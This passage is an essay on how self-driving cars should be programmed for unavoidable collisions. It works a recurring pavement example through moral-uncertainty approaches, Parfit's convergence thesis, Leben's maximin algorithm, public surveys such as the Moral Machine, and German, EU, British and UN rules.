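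Van de Poel proposes instead that people deliberate until their principles and their judgements about cases fit together, treating the theories as sources of reasons rather than as rivals of which only one is true. Designers could imagine how each option might turn out and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under even one credible moral theory. In the pavement example, however, every option is probably unacceptable under at least one such theory. Van de Poel accepts that people must then look for the least unacceptable outcome and may need a decision rule to find it.

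Designers can therefore use moral uncertainty to give the car a single rule without committing themselves to one moral theory. But they still have to choose the theories, the scores, the credences and the rule for combining them, so much of the original choice remains in a different form. The change can still help, because two designers who will never agree about whether bystanders have special protection might agree that the question is open, that K is about 10, and that a 10% chance of so serious a wrong is enough to keep the car off the pavement. They would also have to agree on the combining rule, since under the Borda count the same 10% chance sends the car towards the bystander.

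## Rules that people with different theories could accept

Two designers can accept the same rule, such as "always brake in lane", without sharing a moral theory or agreeing on how likely each theory is to be right. A manufacturer that found such a rule could defend it to both of them without settling which theory is right.

### Whether the best theories converge

Derek Parfit thought that the main moral theories disagree less than their supporters believe. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit revised three of them and compared the results:

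- Kantians should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
- Contractualists should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Rule consequentialists should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit then argued that all three lead to the same principles, so their supporters are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Suppose one set of principles would make things go best if everyone accepted it. Everyone then has a strong impartial reason to choose that set. People who would lose by it also have personal reasons to choose something else, but Parfit thought these never make it irrational to choose the best set. Everyone could therefore rationally choose it. Not everyone could rationally choose a much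 worse set, because the people who lose most under it would have both impartial and personal reasons against it. If the best set is the only one that everyone could rationally choose, Kantians have to accept the same principles as rule consequentialists. Contractualists have to accept them too, because nobody could reasonably reject the only principles that everyone could rationally choose.

The main doubt is whether the people who lose under a principle could rationally accept it. Parfit thought that someone could rationally give up their life to save several strangers, and could also rationally refuse. Suppose the best principles include one that requires cars to minimise expected deaths. In the pavement example, the bystander then has to accept a 70% risk of death to reduce expected deaths by 0.2, even though the car could have hit the wall instead. It may be rational to die for five strangers,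 but accepting this risk is much less clearly rational. If it isn't rational, Kantians should reject the principle, and the theories give different answers in the kind of case where the designers hoped for agreement.

The theories also converge partly because Parfit changed them. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, only the complaints of individuals count, as they did for Anscombe in the case of the scarce drug. Parfit thought contractualists should drop this limit and let the number of people affected count, but a contractualist who keeps it may never reach the rule consequentialist's principles.

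Even if the theories fully converged, the designers would only have a shared test. They would still have to find out which principles make things go best, including whether people's trust in pavements is worth 20 extra deaths in every 100 such crashes.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, looked for a rule that self-interested people would agree to if they had to bargain fairly. His paper *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) takes its idea of fair bargaining from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they can't favour themselves because they don't know whether they will be rich or poor. Rawls thought they would use maximin, making the worst position as good as possible. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben extends the approach to other machines, such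 as rescue drones, and argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures.

Leben's car estimates each person's chance of survival under each option, then picks the option where the lowest of these chances is highest. In the pavement example, the car brakes, because everyone then has at least a 60% chance of survival.

A more extreme case appears in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). A car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger with a 1% chance. Anyone the car doesn't hit has a 99% chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians. This raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%, but it also raises the expected number of deaths from about 1.0 to 3.8. If we swap the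 5% and 1% figures, the car hits the wall instead. A car that minimised expected deaths would choose the wall in both cases.

When options tie, the program removes the tied figures and compares the next-worst ones. If it still can't separate the options, it chooses at random. The result can depend on how many tied figures it removes. If the bystander's risk in the pavement example were also 40%, braking and swerving onto the pavement would tie. Removing one 40% risk from each option would leave two pedestrians at risk under braking and nobody at risk under swerving, so the car would swerve. Removing every 40% risk would leave nothing to compare, so the car would choose at random between endangering three people and endangering one.

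Leben considers three objections. The first is that survival isn't all that matters, because younger people have more of their lives left. Leben accepts that a designer could add a measure of healthy years, but the car would need to know everyone's score. Philosophical Disquisitions notes the social drawbacks of making people carry devices that broadcast it. The second objection is that people gain protection by being fragile, which might discourage them from taking precautions, but such crashes are rare, as with the motorcycle helmets. The third is that the rule lets more people die. Leben replies that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently, which is probably true, but some rules have worse results than others.

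Keeling (2018) rejects the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. There are at least two good reasons to reject it. One is that maximin ignores how many people are at risk. If the case with four pedestrians had a hundred instead, the car would still protect its passenger, although about 95 of the pedestrians would die.

The other is that self-interested people might not choose maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil of ignorance should assume they are equally likely to be anyone and choose whatever gives the best average result. In the pavement example, that again favours swerving onto the pavement, at a 14% risk, over braking, at 24%. Rawls avoided this conclusion by denying people behind the veil knowledge of such probabilities. That may be reasonable for people choosing the basic rules of a society, but it is harder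 to justify in Leben's algorithm, which relies on probabilities of survival and could just as easily count the people in each position.

### One setting for every car

Harsanyi's reasoning reappears in an argument about who should choose the rule a car follows. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) compare a personal ethics setting, which each owner chooses, with a mandatory one that is the same for everybody. They defend the mandatory setting by appealing only to people's interest in staying alive.

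We can put numbers on the argument by removing the pavement from the pavement example. The car can only brake, which puts three pedestrians at a 40% risk of death, or hit the wall, which puts its passenger at a 90% risk. The table gives an owner's risk of death if everyone will be in one such crash and is equally likely to be any of the four people.

| | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise deaths |
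|---|---|---|
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 30% | 0% |
| Owner's car minimises deaths | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Whatever other people choose, the owner is safer in a car that protects its passenger. But if everybody chooses one, everybody's risk is 30%, when it could be 22.5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all. Even owners who are willing to minimise deaths if others do may give up when they see that others don't. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm, and that selfish people should welcome the requirement.

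The argument depends on everyone being equally likely to occupy each position. In this example, anyone who expects to be the passenger in more than about 31% of such crashes does better if all cars protect their passengers. A commuter who drives everywhere could therefore reject the mandatory setting on selfish grounds. Asking the commuter to set aside how they travel means asking them to be fair, so the argument no longer relies on self-interest alone. Hübner and White add that the same reasoning would lead people to accept Harris's survival lottery.

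*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* gives both deontological and utilitarian arguments against personal and mandatory ethics settings, and concludes that cars should have none. But a car without one still does something when it can't stop in time. If every manufacturer relied on ordinary emergency braking, the result would be much like a mandatory setting that nobody had openly chosen.

### Asking the public

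Another way to look for agreement is to ask people. The largest attempt is still the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) report in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions made 40 million decisions. For each decision, a participant saw a drawing of a car that could not avoid killing somebody and chose between two outcomes, such as the death of a woman and the death of a child.

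Awad and colleagues found that people strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to favor women, the fit, those obeying the law, and those of higher social status.

The philosopher John Harris, who invented the survival lottery, attacked the project in "The Immoral Machine" (2020). He denied that public approval could give anyone a moral licence to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, is more sympathetic to surveys but worries about overly simple designs. Foot and Thomson were interested in trolley cases because small changes make people stop favouring the greater number. A survey that leaves out those changes could make a preference for saving more lives look unconditional.

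The experiment also gave people no way to say that a victim's sex or age shouldn't matter. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added such an option in 2020. When the choice was between a young person and an old one, 77.3% of participants in one of their studies, and 61.1% in another, wanted the car to treat the two equally. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that participants were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose at random, even when they did not favour that group.

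Paulo and colleagues argue that "equally" is too vague to program. They prefer "impartiality," by which they mean only that people's personal characteristics don't influence the choice. An impartial car still needs a rule for choosing. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. The researchers gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and social status. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different one of these rules as the impartial option.

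| Condition | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Staying on course | 76% |
| Choosing at random | 67% |
| Alternating | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Staying on course was the most popular rule, perhaps because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. Most people wanted to save the child, a very different result from Bigman and Gray's. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the difference, because their participants had to accept a specific rule and not just the idea of equal treatment. If so, a legislator could get a majority for or against ignoring age by rewording the question.

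These dilemmas always had one victim on each side, so they don't show whether people would still want the car to stay on course if that killed three people instead of one. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves. Although staying on course is impartial, Paulo and colleagues suggest that the car could first exclude that option and then choose at random which of the two to kill.

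In the pavement example, choosing among the three manoeuvres with equal probability would give each pedestrian a 13% risk of death, the bystander 23% and the passenger 30%. A designer who wanted everyone to face the same risk would have to make some manoeuvres more likely than others.

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues went further and turned people's choices into weights a car could use. They gave 89 Dutch university students 24 scenarios that varied in six respects, including physical harm, moral responsibility and whether someone had already had the chance to live a full life. The resulting formula correctly predicted 63.8% of choices in held-back data. No scenario offered a choice between a minor injury and a death, because the researchers expected that such a choice would make people ignore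 everything else. The weights are therefore poor evidence about how many minor injuries should count as much as one death, which is the sort of question the tanker case raises.

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that buyers may care less about these dilemmas than researchers do. In a choice experiment, 1,032 Korean respondents chose between driverless cars that differed in price, annual accident probability, who was liable for accidents, whether the algorithm could be personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. On average, whom the car protected made no significant difference to their choices. Respondents were much more willing to accept cars with a lower accident risk, and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

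Respondents with opposite preferences can look indifferent on average. Men, people in cities and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver, so not all respondents were indifferent. The experiment also measured what people would accept as customers, and someone might buy a car that protects its driver but still vote for a law against such cars.

Surveys can show designers which rules people would trust and reveal considerations the designers have overlooked. When a car could reasonably follow either of two rules, most people's preference for one is a good reason to choose it. A consequentialist also has to know how people will react to a rule to predict its effects.

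A majority can't waive somebody else's right, though. Even if 80% of people wanted cars to swerve onto the pavement, the bystander there would not have consented. The public may also have bad reasons, as its preference for saving people of higher social status suggests. Designers who reject that preference but follow the one for saving more lives are relying on moral arguments that did not come from the survey.

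### What the law has settled

In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and can only steer towards one person or another. Kohler said a court should "certainly not" punish the driver for the death. Kirchmair points out that Kohler's question was whether to punish a person afterwards, whereas lawmakers have to decide beforehand what a whole fleet of cars should do.

Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers and other experts, which published its rules in 2017. Under Rule 7, protecting human life comes before protecting animals and property. Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas between one life and another. The commission thought nobody could standardise or program these decisions in a way that was ethically beyond question. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting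 victims against one another, although programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The last part of Rule 9 is close to the protection that nonconsequentialists give uninvolved people, and in the pavement example it rules out steering onto the pavement. The commission also held that nobody may be obliged to sacrifice themselves for others, which counts against steering into the wall. These rules seem to leave only braking, the option with the most expected deaths. The members disagreed about the reasons for Rule 9. They appealed to human dignity, but also considered the argument that a program could be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. They thought minimising the number of victims might be permissible when several people are already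 in immediate danger, so a car that has to hit either three people or one in the same road could perhaps steer towards the one.

The German parliament adopted only part of this. Under the 2021 statute on autonomous driving, a car needs an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. The statute omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people. It doesn't clearly rule out any option in the pavement example, since all three endanger human life and none depends on anyone's age or gender.

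A government decree of 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The rule says that a car must not put its occupants' protection above other people's. It restricts the reason for a manoeuvre more than the manoeuvre itself. A car may brake in the pavement example because 40% is the lowest individual risk, but not because braking saves its passenger. The rule doesn't forbid the reverse priority, so a car that always sacrificed its passenger would comply.

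The European Union has similar rules for approving driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) bans weighting people by personal characteristics and forbids a car to put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside. In an emergency, the car must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, and its strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are.

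A manufacturer could cite these rules to support any of the three manoeuvres. If minimising risks means minimising the total risk, the car should swerve onto the pavement, where the total is 0.7. If it means keeping the largest individual risk as low as possible, the car should brake. If vulnerability means that a pedestrian's death counts 1.3 times as much as the passenger's, the total for the pavement rises to 0.91, and the car should hit the wall, where the total is 0.9.

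In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, but only for cars that park themselves. In that mode, these cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people who cross their path. At such speeds, lawmakers can reasonably demand that the car always stop. The regulation didn't change the rules for unavoidable risks. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle how cars should handle those risks either. *According to Whose Morals* (2025) describes it as requiring transparency, human oversight and accountability without prescribing moral rules.

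In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The comparison with a careful and competent driver is a little like virtue ethics, while the aim of safer roads is consequentialist. The Act doesn't specify whom such a driver would hit if a collision were unavoidable.

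| Provision | Closest moral idea | Effect in the pavement example | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, Rule 9 (2017) | Constraint against sacrificing uninvolved people | Excludes the pavement | Whether numbers matter among people already in danger |
| German statute (2021) | Harm reduction, with impartiality | Excludes nothing clearly | Numbers, and the status of uninvolved people |
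| German decree (2022) | Impartiality between occupants and others | Excludes favouring the passenger, but no manoeuvre | Whether a car may favour people outside it |
| EU approval rules (2022) | Harm reduction, with extra concern for the vulnerable | Excludes nothing clearly | Whether to minimise total risk or the largest individual risk |
| British Act (2024) | The careful driver, and safer roads overall | Excludes nothing | Any choice between victims |

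Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly avoided the question. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States. Arizona, for example, required a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its automated system failed, but that requirement doesn't help when a car can't stop in time.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to prevent each country from making different rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)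 describe drafts that relied more on safety management and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. China's representative said more work was needed and described national rules with more detailed provisions.

A standard for overall safety can't easily settle a choice between victims. Under the EU rules, for instance, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. Two fleets could both meet that standard even if one swerved onto pavements in rare emergencies and the other never did.

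Kirchmair thinks lawmakers have a duty to decide, because otherwise private companies will. On Kirchmair's reading, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids programming cars to save the larger group, but it may well favour doing so. Road users share a common danger, and before a crash none of them knows whether they will be in the larger group or the smaller one. This argument is weaker for someone on a pavement, who could reply that they had stayed out of the shared danger. Kirchmair also thinks a law meant for software has to contain numbers, so a parliament would have to state openly how many lives justify driving onto a pavement.

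In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) would instead make braking the default, partly because philosophers still disagree about why redirecting a vehicle is permissible. That disagreement doesn't show that redirecting is wrong, and braking also needs a justification when it leads to more deaths. But people who reason very differently support braking. Leben's maximin favours it in the pavement example, the German commission's rules seem to leave no other option, and staying on course was the most popular impartial rule among Paulo and colleagues' participants. A legislator could also check whether a car had followed the rule.

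It would be much harder to check whether a car had followed the ban on putting its occupants first. The EU rules require cars to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts, when they detect a collision, and the reason for each event "as appropriate". The rules don't require a car to record the manoeuvres it rejected or the risks it estimated for each person. After a crash like the pavement example, investigators could see from this record that the car had braked, but not whether it did so to protect its passenger.
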